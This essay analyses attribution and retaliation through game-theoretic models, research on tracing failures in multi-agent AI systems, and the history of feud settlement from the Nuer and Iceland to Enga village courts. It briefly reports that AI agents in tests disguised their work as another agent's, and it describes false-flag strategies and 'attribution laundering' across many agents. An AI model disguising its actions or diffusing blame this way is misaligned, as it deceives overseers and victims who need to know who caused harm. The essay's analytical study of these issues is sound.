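The model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the systems affected, the location of the servers and the style of the code. The defender then chooses whether to retaliate, and against whom.

The defender can make three kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, it perceives an attack when there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database that turned out to be a test by hackers the party's Michigan branch had hired. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. The Stuxnet worm disrupted Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In misidentification,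 or misattribution, the defender blames the wrong attacker.

Payoffs are scaled so that the defender loses 1 by striking an innocent party. Retaliation also brings the defender a benefit y, between 0 and 1, for instance by disrupting the attack or building a reputation. The defender therefore gets y if the suspect is guilty and y − 1 if the suspect is innocent. If the probability of guilt is β, retaliation is worth y − (1 − β) on average, so the defender should retaliate only if y exceeds 1 − β, the probability that the suspect is innocent. With a benefit of 0.6, the defender needs to be more than 40% sure the suspect is guilty, and with a benefit of 0.25, more than 75% sure.

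A party gains x from attacking and loses 1 if it suffers retaliation. It attacks if x is greater than the amount by which attacking raises its risk of retaliation. A party that expects to be blamed whether or not it attacks therefore has little reason to hold back.

### Hiding behind a more aggressive rival

Suppose Birch has two rivals that sometimes attack it on purpose. Alder attacks in 10% of periods and a third retailer, Cedar, in 2%. Birch notices every attack, and its evidence points to the right culprit 80% of the time and to the other rival 20% of the time.

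The evidence correctly points to Cedar in 1.6% of periods (80% of 2%) and wrongly points to Cedar in 2% of periods (20% of 10%). When it points to Cedar, the probability that Cedar is guilty is therefore 1.6/3.6, or 0.44. If a justified strike on Cedar is worth 0.6 to Birch, this is just enough for Birch to retaliate. (The model lets a defender strike two suspects for one attack, so Birch might hit Alder as well.)

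If Alder's attack rate doubles to 20%, evidence wrongly points to Cedar in 4% of periods instead of 2%. The probability that Cedar is guilty when the evidence points to it falls to 1.6/5.6, or 0.29. Birch therefore stops retaliating against Cedar, although neither Cedar's behaviour nor the quality of the evidence has changed. With these numbers, Birch doesn't retaliate against Cedar as long as Cedar attacks no more than a sixth as often as Alder, so doubling Alder's rate raises Cedar's limit from 1.7% of periods to 3.3%.

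Baliga and colleagues prove the general result that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before, and usually more. Attacks don't escalate without limit, because suspicion of each attacker depends on how often it attacks relative to the others. If Alder and Cedar both double their attacks, each is as suspect as it was before. In MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy*, Wolitzky gives the example that North Korea and Iran can attack with impunity if the US responds to every cyberattack by retaliating against Russia and China.

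Cedar can hide its role better by imitating Alder. Suppose it disguises its attacks so that 80% of them point to Alder, while Alder still attacks in 10% of periods and Cedar in 2%. Both rivals' attacks now produce the same mix of evidence, so the evidence doesn't help Birch tell them apart. Whatever Birch finds, Alder is guilty with probability 10/12, or 83%, and Cedar with probability 17%. Birch never retaliates against Cedar and may blame Alder for Cedar's attacks.

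Other things being equal, a false-flag attacker does best to imitate a party that is already aggressive, or one whose attacks are easy to detect, identify or copy. If a party is easy to identify, evidence against it is usually right, so the defender has less reason to suspect anyone else. American authorities say Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. By then, North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. In tests, AI agents have also disguised their work as another agent's.

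The attackers in this model use false flags only to escape retaliation, and none of them gains when another suffers. In practice, competitors often gain from each other's losses. If Alder and Birch knock out each other's ordering systems, their customers may go to Cedar, so Cedar has a reason to start the quarrel. Baliga makes a similar point about states in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), where he says that anyone who wanted a war between the US and China would have every reason to fake a Chinese hack. One such attack would be enough to start an echo between two strict tit-for-tat players.

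### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Many improvements in attribution do strengthen deterrence. Fewer false alarms make every warning more credible. If Birch also got false alarms pointing to Cedar in 1% of periods, the probability that Cedar was guilty in the original example would fall from 0.44 to 0.35, too low for Birch to retaliate. Better detection helps if the defender correctly identifies who carried out the newly detected attacks, or if detection improves equally for all attackers and identification stays as accurate.

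A defender can even be better off missing an attack than detecting it without knowing who did it. After the 1998 mistake, the US had reason to doubt any evidence against Iraq, since attacks by teenage hackers could leave the same evidence. If the US could not detect the teenagers' attacks, evidence pointing to Iraq would be more convincing, and Iraq would have more reason to fear retaliation.

Detecting more attacks backfires when the new evidence points to the wrong party. In an example by Baliga and colleagues, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first, Iran misses a third of Israel's attacks and identifies the rest correctly. It misses a third of Saudi Arabia's attacks, blames Israel for another third and correctly identifies the remaining third. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is therefore always right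 and evidence against Israel is right 76% of the time, so Iran retaliates on either. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at half.

Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss look Saudi. Evidence against Saudi Arabia is now right only 38% of the time, so Iran stops acting on it, and Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, which cuts the reliability of the evidence against Israel to 62%. Iran stops acting on that too, so it never retaliates and both countries attack whenever they can.

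Deterrence can also suffer when a defender refines evidence that was already strong enough to act on. Suppose the US sometimes retaliates for attacks that seem to come from North Korean servers, and then discovers a snippet of code that only North Koreans use. An attack that contains the snippet is certainly North Korean, but a suspected attack without it now looks more like a false alarm, so the US is less willing to retaliate. In a numerical version of this example, the snippet turns up in a quarter of attacks, and certain punishment for that quarter is not enough to deter North Korea, whose attack rate rises from 25% to 33% of its opportunities. A logging system that catches only some of a rival's attacks could have the same effect by making the others look like accidents.

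These results assume that attackers know what the defender can detect. An improvement that they don't know about can only help the defender.

Adding a milder form of retaliation can also weaken deterrence. A defender that is unsure of the culprit will be tempted to use it instead of a harsher one, and attackers who foresee this have less to fear. In the model, adding a harsher option always strengthens deterrence. This does not contradict the case for keeping the response ratio below 1, because the model ends with the defender's retaliation and nobody strikes back. It accounts for a possible spiral only through a fixed penalty for hitting an innocent party. Between agents that will meet again, a harsher response to the wrong party can start a larger conflict.

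### Committing to a rule in advance

A defender that decides after an attack can no longer prevent it, so it weighs only the benefit of retaliating against the risk of hitting an innocent party. A defender that commits to a rule beforehand can also consider how the rule will affect attackers. States commit by publishing a doctrine or delegating authority to commanders, and a firm could commit by writing the rule into its agent's code. Baliga and colleagues prove that under the best commitment, no attacker attacks more often than it would if the defender had not committed. The defender retaliates more readily after some signals but may retaliate less after others.

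In one of their examples, a defender can get two kinds of warning. A clear warning is three times as likely after an attack as without one, while an ambiguous warning is equally likely either way. If the defender can't commit to a retaliation policy in advance, the attacker strikes at every opportunity. Attacks are then so common that half of the ambiguous warnings follow an attack, and the defender retaliates after half the warnings of each kind. The defender's best commitment is to retaliate after three quarters of the clear warnings and never after an ambiguous one. The attacker then strikes only when it has a lot to gain. Retaliating after ambiguous warnings doesn't deter the attacker, because attacking doesn't make those warnings more likely.

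As deterrence improves, false alarms make up a growing share of the remaining warnings, so retaliating after every warning hits more innocent parties for each attack it punishes. Baliga and colleagues raise this as an objection to calls for a more aggressive policy across the board. One proposal they discuss would hold governments responsible for every cyberattack launched from their territory. If Birch's agent followed a similar rule for servers, Cedar could provoke a strike on Alder by renting space on a machine that Alder uses and attacking from there.

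An advance commitment deters only attackers that know about it and believe it. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a defender that can send noisy signals about its ability to retaliate but cannot reliably identify who attacked it. In some equilibria, the signals deter the attacker. In another, the defender does better by luring the attacker into attacking more. An agent may therefore advertise its ability to retaliate in order to invite attacks.

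### When neither side knows who started it

The defender in these models responds to a single attack. In a long quarrel, each side knows whom it is fighting but may not know who started it, or whether the other side is hostile or only responding to an earlier mistake. *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014) shows how such a quarrel can start by accident and why it eventually stops.

Two groups take turns acting, with a new representative each time. A normal group prefers peace if it expects peace and fighting if it expects fighting, but there is a small chance that the other group always fights. Each representative sees only a signal of the other side's last action, and a peaceful action sometimes looks aggressive. One misreading is enough to start a fight, because the representative who perceives aggression responds with aggression, and the next one on the other side, who doesn't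 know about the misreading, does the same.

The fighting stops because aggression becomes weaker evidence of hostility as time passes. Write m for the initial probability that the other group always fights, and π for the probability of misreading a peaceful action. A representative who sees aggression after t moves puts the probability that the other group always fights at

m / (m + (1 − m)(1 − (1 − π)ᵗ)).

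The term (1 − π)ᵗ is the chance that no misreading has occurred so far. It shrinks with every move, which makes it more likely that the fighting began by accident. If m is 10% and π is 5%, the probability that the other side always fights is 69% after one move, 33% after five and just under 25% after eight. If trying peace is worthwhile once this probability falls below 25%, the representative on the eighth move tries it. Unless the other group always fights, peace then returns until the next misreading, when the count starts again.

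Rarer misreadings do not necessarily make the groups much better off. If π is 1% and the threshold is still 25%, the trial of peace comes after 41 moves instead of eight, because apparent aggression is now stronger evidence of hostility. Fights start less often but last longer. At either error rate, a misreading starts a fight in about a third of the cycles between one trial of peace and the next. The loss disappears only when both misreadings and permanently hostile groups become very rare. Fights also last longer on average when groups gain less from peace, lose less from fighting, or lose more when they move peacefully and meet aggression.

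In another version, the representatives don't know how many moves have passed. They then respond to apparent aggression by trying peace with a constant probability, much as generous tit-for-tat does, though their forgiveness comes from reasoning about how the fight probably began rather than from a built-in rule. It also depends on doubt about who started the fight. A group that learned it had done so would stop at once, because the other side's aggression would no longer be evidence of hostility. Some feuding societies removed part of this doubt by requiring a killer to declare the killing. Full logs could do the same for AI agents, but, as with contrite tit-for-tat, only if they go back to the start of the quarrel. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that trials of peace keep recurring when the representatives can see a fixed number of past signals, however large.

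Their result applies to rivals that would rather leave each other alone. If the representatives played a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium would be constant fighting, because none of them stays long enough to benefit from a reputation. Trials of peace could therefore end a quarrel that began with Alder's faulty update, but not one with a rival that profits from sabotage.

Doubt about the culprit might also keep a conflict from spreading. Suppose Birch wrongly retaliates against Cedar. Cedar may strike back if it can tell who struck it, which would draw a third firm into the conflict, but it may do nothing if it can't. Baliga and colleagues suggest that misattribution could contain a conflict in this way, but they leave the idea to future models in which every player can be both attacker and victim.

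### Tracing a failure to one AI agent

The models take the quality of the evidence as given. For AI agents, the closest measurements come from research on failure attribution, in which a program reads the log of a failed task and works out which agent caused the failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents. The culprit is the agent that made the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, and in the first round each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

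Failure attribution became considerably more accurate in 2026. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) traces the handoffs between agents backwards from the final result, so that the attributing language model can focus on the steps that contributed to it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) shortlists suspect steps and has a model judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small statistical program on labelled failures.

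| Study | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, automatically built systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA, 156 steps on average | about 52% | 22–24% |
| Duan and colleagues | Errors planted by researchers | about 85% | about 90% |
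| Duan and colleagues | Natural failures | not reported | 27–37% |

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar overall accuracy, 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step, using a method that first filters out irrelevant steps. Random guessing on Who&When finds the right agent in 12% to 29% of cases, so these methods clearly beat chance. But long logs are still difficult, and natural errors are much harder to locate than planted ones. The program by Duan and colleagues also struggled with planted errors in agent frameworks missing from its training data. It found the right step 49% of the time, no better than always choosing the last step. A victim investigating a rival's agent may well face an unfamiliar system.

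If Birch's evidence were right 70% of the time instead of 80%, evidence against Cedar in the original example would be correct only 32% of the time. The comparison between failure attribution and an investigation between rivals is rough, because the agents in Who&When work on the same team, none of them is trying to hide, and the investigator has the whole log. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating harm by groups of agents, points out that when agents belong to several organisations, no party holds the whole record.

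Even a complete record may not identify a single culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises benchmarks that accept only one answer, since experts can reasonably disagree about what caused a failure. *HANSARD* describes a way to exploit this ambiguity, called attribution laundering, which spreads a harmful act over many interchangeable agents. If any of ten agents would have stepped in for another, correcting one agent's behaviour would not change the outcome, so a test that looks for a single decisive error finds no culprit.

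### From the agent to its principal

A victim that knows which agent harmed it may still not know whose agent it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) finds that there is no reliable way to trace a harmful agent to the operator that deployed it. It proposes working through the companies that host the language models many agents run on. Such a company could identify the responsible deployment and warn, slow or suspend it, and an authority with the legal power to do so could obtain the account details. This would not help with an agent that runs on its principal's own hardware.

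The principal's intent is even harder to establish. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent system OpenClaw, sorts an agent's actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those it started on its own, and those investigators cannot classify. Investigators can often use a session's record to trace an action back through the agent's reasoning to the user's request. But a language model can respond differently to the same input, so even a complete record of the inputs may leave more than one explanation. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law article, argues that an AI system's autonomy obscures what the people behind it intended and could have foreseen, especially when several agents interact.

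Suppose Birch is 70% sure which agent flooded its system, 90% sure which principal that agent acts for if it has the right agent, and 60% sure that the principal intended the harm if both are right. Multiplying these probabilities gives only a 38% chance that the principal it suspects attacked it deliberately. Birch needs less evidence to request restitution than to retaliate, because Alder can owe compensation even for an accident. A mistaken request is also easier to correct, since Birch can return a payment if Cedar turns out to be the culprit, but it cannot undo an outage it caused in retaliation.

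## History and ethnography: how feuding societies made peace

Many societies have lived without police or courts that could enforce a judgment. After a killing, the victim's relatives had to decide, like Birch's agent, whom to blame, how hard to hit back and when to stop. Historians and anthropologists have recorded the procedures some of these societies used to end feuds. They know much more about the rules than about the number of deaths, so the older cases are better evidence of how a procedure worked than of how often it kept the peace.

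### The Nuer leopard-skin chief

The Nuer herd cattle in what is now South Sudan. According to *The Nuer* (Evans-Pritchard, 1940), a killer went straight to the home of a leopard-skin chief, a ritual specialist whom nobody had to obey. The killer could not eat or drink until the chief had cut his arm to let out the dead man's blood. He then stayed as the chief's guest, because nobody was allowed to shed blood in the chief's homestead. The dead man's kin watched for a chance to spear him if he left, though not very persistently.

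The chief waited some weeks, until the family had held the mortuary ceremony and tempers had cooled a little. He found out what cattle the killer's kin owned, then asked the victim's kin to accept cattle in place of a life. Honour required them to refuse. Distant relatives, who would receive none of the cattle and so had less pride at stake, argued for accepting. If the close kin still refused, the chief rubbed ashes on an ox, began to pronounce a curse and raised his spear to kill the animal. One of the family would then seize his arm and agree to the compensation, which let the family say they had given way only to honour the chief. Evans-Pritchard compares the negotiation to a game in which everybody knows when to be firm and when to yield.

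Full compensation for a killing was forty to fifty head of cattle, which the killer's kin might take years to hand over. Once they had handed over about twenty, the two sides held the ceremonies of atonement, and the killer's kin could move around fairly safely. Some of the cattle paid for a wife married in the dead man's name, so that he would have heirs. If each side had lost a man, both still paid, perhaps twenty head each.

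The chief was a go-between who did not judge the case and could not make anyone pay. He often earned nothing for this work. In many areas he came from outside the dominant clan, which made it easier for him to deal with both sides. Identifying the offender was rarely a problem, since killers came forward for the ritual and Nuer seldom denied harming someone. They justified the harm as a response to an earlier wrong, and the settlement took both claims into account.

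Settlements did not reliably end feuds. The bride's sons were expected to avenge the dead man one day, and close kin on the two sides avoided each other at dances for years because a single bump could restart the fighting. Nuer told Evans-Pritchard that "a feud never ends".

Another custom applied before anyone had died. When a man speared somebody from a nearby village, his own village sent the wounded man's people the spear, so that they could treat it magically, and a sheep for sacrifice. If the wounded man died anyway, his kin were likely to accept compensation without much reluctance. Alder could similarly send Birch the details of its faulty update during the outage, before Birch had decided what the outage meant.

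These methods worked best between people with close ties. Neighbours settled quickly, and a man who killed his cousin owed only about twenty cattle. Unsettled feuds accumulated between large sections of a tribe. Evans-Pritchard explains in *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan* (1940) that nobody offered or demanded compensation for a killing between tribes, and that war was the only possible response.

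### Declared and secret killings in Iceland

Iceland had laws and courts from about 930 until it submitted to the Norwegian king in 1262–64, but it had no executive to enforce judgments. Its law made killers responsible for identifying themselves. *Adjudication of Disputes in the Icelandic Commonwealth* (Gogłoza 2020) explains that a killer had twelve hours to go to the first house where he would be safe from the victim's relatives, announce what he had done and say where the body lay. He also had to protect the body from birds and animals. If he failed to do this, he counted as a murderer and could no longer plead self-defence. *Choosing the Avenger* (Miller 1983) notes that early English and Norman law also distinguished open killing from secret murder.

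Under the rule, a killer was worse off hiding the killing than confessing to it, and the victim's family was less likely to take revenge on the wrong man. The rule did not guarantee an honest account. *Bringing Murder to Light* (Vandonkelaar 2018) shows that characters in the Icelandic sagas also used the ritual announcement to hide their guilt.

The law limited retaliation too. A wounded person had the right to strike back only until the next General Assembly opened. Someone attacked by a group could accuse all its members of taking part, but could blame the wounds on no more than three of them.

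Most serious disputes in Iceland went to arbitration. Sigurðsson's *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland* reconstructs the process from the sagas and law books. Go-betweens, often people with friends or relatives on both sides, first arranged a temporary truce. The disputants then shook hands on a promise to accept the arbitrators' decision, and each side usually named the same number of arbitrators. If there were only two and they disagreed, they drew lots, and the winner swore an oath before announcing the verdict. The disputants often agreed beforehand on the kind of penalty, for instance by ruling out exile or the loss of land, so that neither side risked everything by submitting to a judgment.

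The arbitrators compared the injuries on both sides and set a fine to compensate for the difference. If Alder and Birch had each suffered a forty-minute outage of equal cost, neither would owe anything, whereas under the Nuer custom both would pay. Offsetting injuries this way requires fewer payments, but it rewards a victim for retaliating before the case is heard, because retaliation settles a debt that might never be paid in money.

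In one case from around 1180, a chieftain's wife tried to gouge out the eye of a rival, Hvamm-Sturla, and wounded him in the face. Her husband let Sturla set his own compensation. This was a recognised way of showing respect, and the injured party was expected to ask for little, but Sturla demanded the equivalent of 240 cows. Jón Loptsson, the most powerful chieftain in the country, got the claim down to thirty by giving Sturla presents and offering to foster his son. Sturla could accept the smaller sum because he kept his honour and gained a valuable ally.

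Arbitration failed when the loser would not comply. Sturla's dispute with another chieftain, Einarr, began in about 1157 over the paternity of a child. A bishop fined Einarr, who didn't pay. Each man then obtained a sentence of exile against the other, they seized each other's property, and Einarr burned Sturla's farm. The bishop then gave a second verdict, which left Sturla dissatisfied. The two fought a battle in 1171, and the quarrel ended only when the country's two most powerful chieftains gave a verdict the following year.

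Sigurðsson regards such long feuds as exceptions. He finds that arbitration settled almost all major disputes, mostly within weeks or months, and argues that Miller and the historian Jesse Byock underrate it by treating it as one method among many. The disagreement is hard to resolve because everyone relies on sagas, whose authors chose quarrels worth telling and often wrote centuries after the events. According to the publisher's summary of Miller's *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking*, people in the sagas could not get even "without going one better". If so, the response ratio was above 1, and quarrels would have grown until an outsider intervened.

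### English prices for injuries

The arbitrators in Iceland judged each injury on its merits, but early English kings set fixed prices. A wergild, or "man-price", was the sum a killer owed for a life, and lesser injuries had their own prices. Under the laws of Æthelberht of Kent, from around 600, killing a man cost 100 shillings. In the version that Fordham University reproduces, cutting off a foot cost fifty shillings, a great toe ten and a wounded sinew three. According to Denning (2013), the killer had to pay 20 of the 100 shillings at the graveside and the rest within forty days. The family thus received part of the payment when they were angriest, and the killer had time to raise the rest.

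A price list removes one cause of escalation by fixing the payment for each injury, even a lost toe, so that neither side can overestimate its own losses. Families could still have other disputes, because prices depended on the victim's rank. The Kent Archaeological Society's *Concerning Laws of the Mercians, probably 9th century* gives an ordinary freeman's wergild as 200 shillings and a thegn's, or nobleman's, as 1,200. A family that had lost a freeman and then killed a thegn in return still owed 1,000 shillings.

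The lists don't show what people actually paid. The Ames Foundation's *English Legal History Seminar* warns that historians know almost nothing about how disputes were resolved in Æthelberht's Kent. It also doubts that accidents and deliberate injuries were treated the same, and quotes the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that even a dog knows the difference between being stumbled over and being kicked.

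### Truces under the Albanian Kanun

In the mountains of northern Albania, families followed the Kanun, a body of customary law that the Franciscan priest Shtjefën Gjeçov wrote down in the early twentieth century. The basic rule was a head for a head. A killer had to turn the body face up, put the dead man's weapon beside it and send word to the family, so that they would not suspect anyone else.

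The killer's family then sent go-betweens to ask for a *besa*, a pledge of truce. The first truce lasted twenty-four hours, during which the killer had to attend the funeral and the meal afterwards. The village could then ask for another thirty days. When a truce ran out, the men at risk often shut themselves up at home, some for years. To end the feud for good, friends of the victim's family or a priest negotiated a settlement, guarantors vouched for any payment, and the two families ate together.

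A truce with an end date is easier to grant than forgiveness, because the victim's family gives up nothing permanently. Whole tribes made such pledges too. In 1908, after the Young Turk Revolution, four Albanian tribes swore to stop feuding with others until 6 November.

The Kanun's detailed rules did not prevent a great deal of killing. In the late Ottoman period, feuds and vendettas accounted for 19% of male deaths in the province around Shkodër and killed about 600 people a year in western Kosovo. The toll could have been higher without the truces.

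### Why relatives paid and why they died

In all these societies, relatives shared responsibility for a killing. Suppose ten related households split a payment of fifty cattle equally. Each household loses five, including the nine that gained nothing from the killing. Those nine have a strong reason to calm a hot-tempered relative, and they know him far better than the victim's family does. But the killer pays only a tenth of the total, so shared payment deters well only if his relatives can control him or make him repay them. In Iceland, the schedule of payments extended to fourth cousins but omitted the killer. Miller thinks the killer's relatives would have made sure he contributed.

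Shared responsibility also helps when witnesses know only which family the culprit belongs to, because the family can still pay. But it gives avengers more people to kill. A Nuer avenger could kill the slayer or any of his close relatives on his father's side, though not his cousins on his mother's side. Later versions of the Kanun exposed every male in the killer's household to revenge, and for the first twenty-four hours his cousins and nephews as well. A Norwegian law introduced in Iceland in about 1270, which Miller quotes, condemned the "barbaric custom" of killing the best man in the killer's family even if that man knew nothing of the crime.

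Killing a family's most important man returns more harm than was received, though it appears to take one life for one. It also punishes the person perhaps most able to restrain the others. If avengers choose their targets by importance, a family's peaceful members gain little from staying out of trouble.

The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin modelled two ways for groups to keep the peace. In one, each group punishes its own offenders and the other group ignores the offence. In the other, an offence by one person leads to retaliation against anybody in that person's group, and fear of this deters offences. Both work as long as nobody makes a mistake. After an accident, however, only one person is punished if groups discipline their own members, whereas retaliation sets the two groups against each other.

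English law moved towards holding fewer people responsible for a killing. The *Dooms of Edmund (942-46)* made the killer alone liable to the feud unless he paid the full wergild within twelve months, with or without his friends' help. His relatives could either help him pay or escape liability by abandoning him, as long as they gave him no food or protection. Avengers therefore had less excuse for killing a relative in his place.

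The closest parallel for AI agents is the liability of masters for their servants. The Kentish *Dooms of Hlothaere and Eadric* (685-86) required a master whose servant killed a nobleman to hand over the servant and pay the value of three ordinary men. If the servant had escaped, the master had to pay the value of a fourth man and swear, with others supporting his oath, that he could not catch the servant. A similar rule would require Alder to stop the agent that caused the outage and compensate Birch. Alder would owe more if it could no longer produce the agent or its records, which would remove the advantage of deleting them.

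### Peace in the feud

Relatives by marriage could also help end feuds. In 1955 the anthropologist Max Gluckman argued that cross-cutting ties limit feuds. People marry outside their own group, make friends elsewhere and live among neighbours who aren't kin, so almost any quarrel will involve somebody with close ties to both sides. That person loses whichever side wins, and so has an interest in a settlement. Where such ties were missing, families created them through marriage. Old English had a word for a woman in such a marriage, *freoðuwebbe*, or peace-weaver.

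Evans-Pritchard's observations fit this argument. His informants told him that groups that had often intermarried were unlikely to feud. Villagers would remind a dead man's ghost that vengeance was impossible because nobody would be left alive if neighbours and kin kept up a feud.

But people who intermarried also lived close together. In Evans-Pritchard's view, the Nuer paid compensation mainly because they feared violence from the injured man's kin, and that threat was credible only at close range. His account therefore doesn't show whether neighbours settled quickly because they were related, because they were afraid, or because they had to share pasture and water.

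Miller doubts that cross-cutting ties prevented much violence. In one saga, a man named Styr fought for his cousins against his own son-in-law and killed a man on the son-in-law's side. He then switched sides and killed one of his cousins' followers to balance the first killing. The hero of *Beowulf* predicts that revenge seldom waits long after a killing, even when a good bride is given in marriage to make peace. People kept arranging such marriages, apparently because they thought even a small chance of peace was worth having.

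A broader objection is that accounts like Gluckman's describe how order should have worked and include too little about the people killed. Evans-Pritchard gives no count of killings or settlements. He attended only one discussion between a chief and a dead man's family, in unusual circumstances, and never saw a chief settle an ordinary dispute. British forces had also broken Nuer resistance between 1928 and 1930, so some of the calm he observed may have resulted from the conquest.

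Favourable accounts of stateless medieval Iceland have attracted the same criticism. *Discovering Law*, a paper on Iceland's private legal system, repeats the economist David Friedman's estimate that the average rate of killing in the country's most violent period was similar to the murder rate in the modern United States. In *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*, Gogłoza (2018) disputes such accounts. A murder rate calculated from sagas can only be rough, and even if this one is right, the United States is violent by the standards of other rich countries.

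### Village courts among the Enga

The data on the Enga of highland Papua New Guinea are much better. In *Toward peace* (2012), the anthropologist Polly Wiessner and the law graduate Nitze Pupu analysed 501 recent wars and 129 sessions of customary courts, and compared them with data from before colonial rule. They also conducted more than 300 interviews, according to IIRP's *Ancient justice finds new life*. A war here means organised fighting between clans (350 to 1,000 people each) that ended in a peace agreement.

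The Enga had begun paying compensation to their enemies in about 1850, when exchange networks were growing that eventually involved 60,000 people and hundreds of thousands of pigs. Fighting interrupted this trade, so peace was worth paying for. Australian administrators suppressed the wars from the 1950s, but they resumed in the 1970s, shortly before independence. In 1990 young men began using shotguns and semi-automatic rifles, and clans hired gunmen known as "Rambos". About 500 wars between 1991 and 2010 killed 4,816 people, around 1% of the population. The University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012) gives the average number of deaths per war:

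| Period | Deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–95 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–05 | 10 |
| 2006–10 | 5 |

Between the first and last five-year periods, the share of wars with more than fifty deaths fell from 9% to 1%, and the share with one to five deaths rose from 23% to 74%. The number of wars kept increasing until about 2009, so the improvement came at first from stopping fights early, which is what a remedy for spirals should do, and only later from fewer fights starting.

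Wiessner and Pupu give much of the credit to village courts, where elected local leaders serve as magistrates and apply custom. They negotiate ceasefires and then arrange compensation, usually in pigs. Of the cases that reach the village courts, 98% end in a compensation order, a mediated settlement or an agreement to negotiate further. In the state's district courts, only 10% end in a fine or jail. In most of the rest, witnesses don't appear, or the parties withdraw the case and go to the village court. These figures measure how often each court produces an outcome, and an agreement to negotiate can still fail.

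The courts cannot be the whole explanation, because the branch that deals with tribal wars dates from 1982 and so already existed when the killing was at its worst. Wiessner recalls an elder who tried to settle a conflict in those years and was told by armed young men that his day had come and gone. She and Pupu point to two other causes: war had exhausted and impoverished people, and the churches supported peace once people wanted it. The study has no comparison group of clans that were equally tired of fighting but had no courts. Disarmament does not explain the fall in deaths per war, since the rifles were still there. Most plausibly, exhaustion made clans willing to stop and the courts gave them a way to do it. *Collective Action for War and for Peace* (Wiessner 2019) compares how hard it is to organise people for each and finds that leaders have to appeal to reason, emotion and ritual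 together.

Wiessner and Pupu warned that wars could return because of discontented young men, conflict over natural resources, and clans so large that members would not pay for kin they barely knew. Large-scale killing did return. A battle in the Wapenamanda district killed at least 26 men in February 2024, and fighting near the Porgera gold mine killed at least 20 people that September.

### The 1990 campaign in Kosovo

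A mass campaign in Kosovo asked feuding families to forgive without the compensation that the Enga courts relied on. Students, professors and trade unionists organised it in 1990, led by the folklorist Anton Çetta. Volunteers visited the families and urged them to give up revenge, and those that agreed announced their forgiveness in front of a crowd. The largest gathering, on 1 May 1990, drew between 100,000 and 500,000 people. Over three years, about a third of the population took part in such gatherings. By 1992 the campaign had ended at least 1,200 feuds, and Kosovo reportedly had no homicides in 1993.

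Public forgiveness let a man give up revenge without looking weak, as he might have after a private settlement. Because he forgave before thousands of people, alongside hundreds of other families, he looked patriotic. The crowd also witnessed his promise, which made it harder to break.

These results are nonetheless difficult to interpret. Kosovo's Albanians were under growing pressure from Serbia, and the organisers argued that Albanians should stop killing one another because Serbia was killing them. A shared enemy might have reduced feuding without the campaign, and it certainly made forgiveness easier to ask for. The figure of zero homicides in a population of nearly two million is also suspicious, because many Albanians had broken with the Serbian-run institutions that recorded deaths. The number of feuds ended is firmer evidence, although it does not show how many would otherwise have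 led to another killing.

Feuds revived in remote parts of Albania after communism collapsed and the state lost control. A 2018 study using police records counted 704 affected families, 113 of which had left the country.

### Violence interrupters

Since around 2000, American cities have tried something similar on a smaller scale with violence interrupters. These are outreach workers, often former gang members, who look for people likely to shoot or be shot. After a shooting, they visit the victim's friends and relatives and try to talk them out of revenge. These go-betweens have personal credibility but no power to punish, and they usually have no compensation to offer.

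The results vary widely between cities. In 2023, Daniel Webster and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University evaluated Baltimore's Safe Streets programme by comparing its neighbourhoods with a weighted mix of similar ones. In the five longest-running sites, homicides were 32% below the expected level over the first four years. Across all eleven sites, non-fatal shootings were 23% lower, but the newer sites showed no clear effect on homicides. In Pittsburgh, Jeremy Wilson and Steven Chermak found in 2011 that homicides did not fall, and that aggravated assaults and gun assaults rose relative to comparison areas.

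Neither city assigned the programme to neighbourhoods at random. Officials tend to choose places where violence has just peaked, and violence often falls after a peak anyway. Policing changed during the same years, and with only a few sites per city, one bad feud can alter the result. The programmes also differed, as Pittsburgh's workers gave less attention to stopping retaliation directly. The evidence therefore gives some hope that a go-between without money or authority can succeed, but it does not establish how large the effect would be.

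### How states took over punishment

In much of Europe, feuding declined as rulers took over the right to punish. They often began by regulating feuds, as Edmund did when he limited revenge to the killer. In Scotland, the crown worked through private settlements for centuries. Grant's *Murder will Out* summarises the historian Jenny Wormald's finding that the king would pardon a killer on condition that he compensated the victim's kin. The threat of royal punishment gave killers a reason to pay, and the kin received money they would not have got from a hanging.

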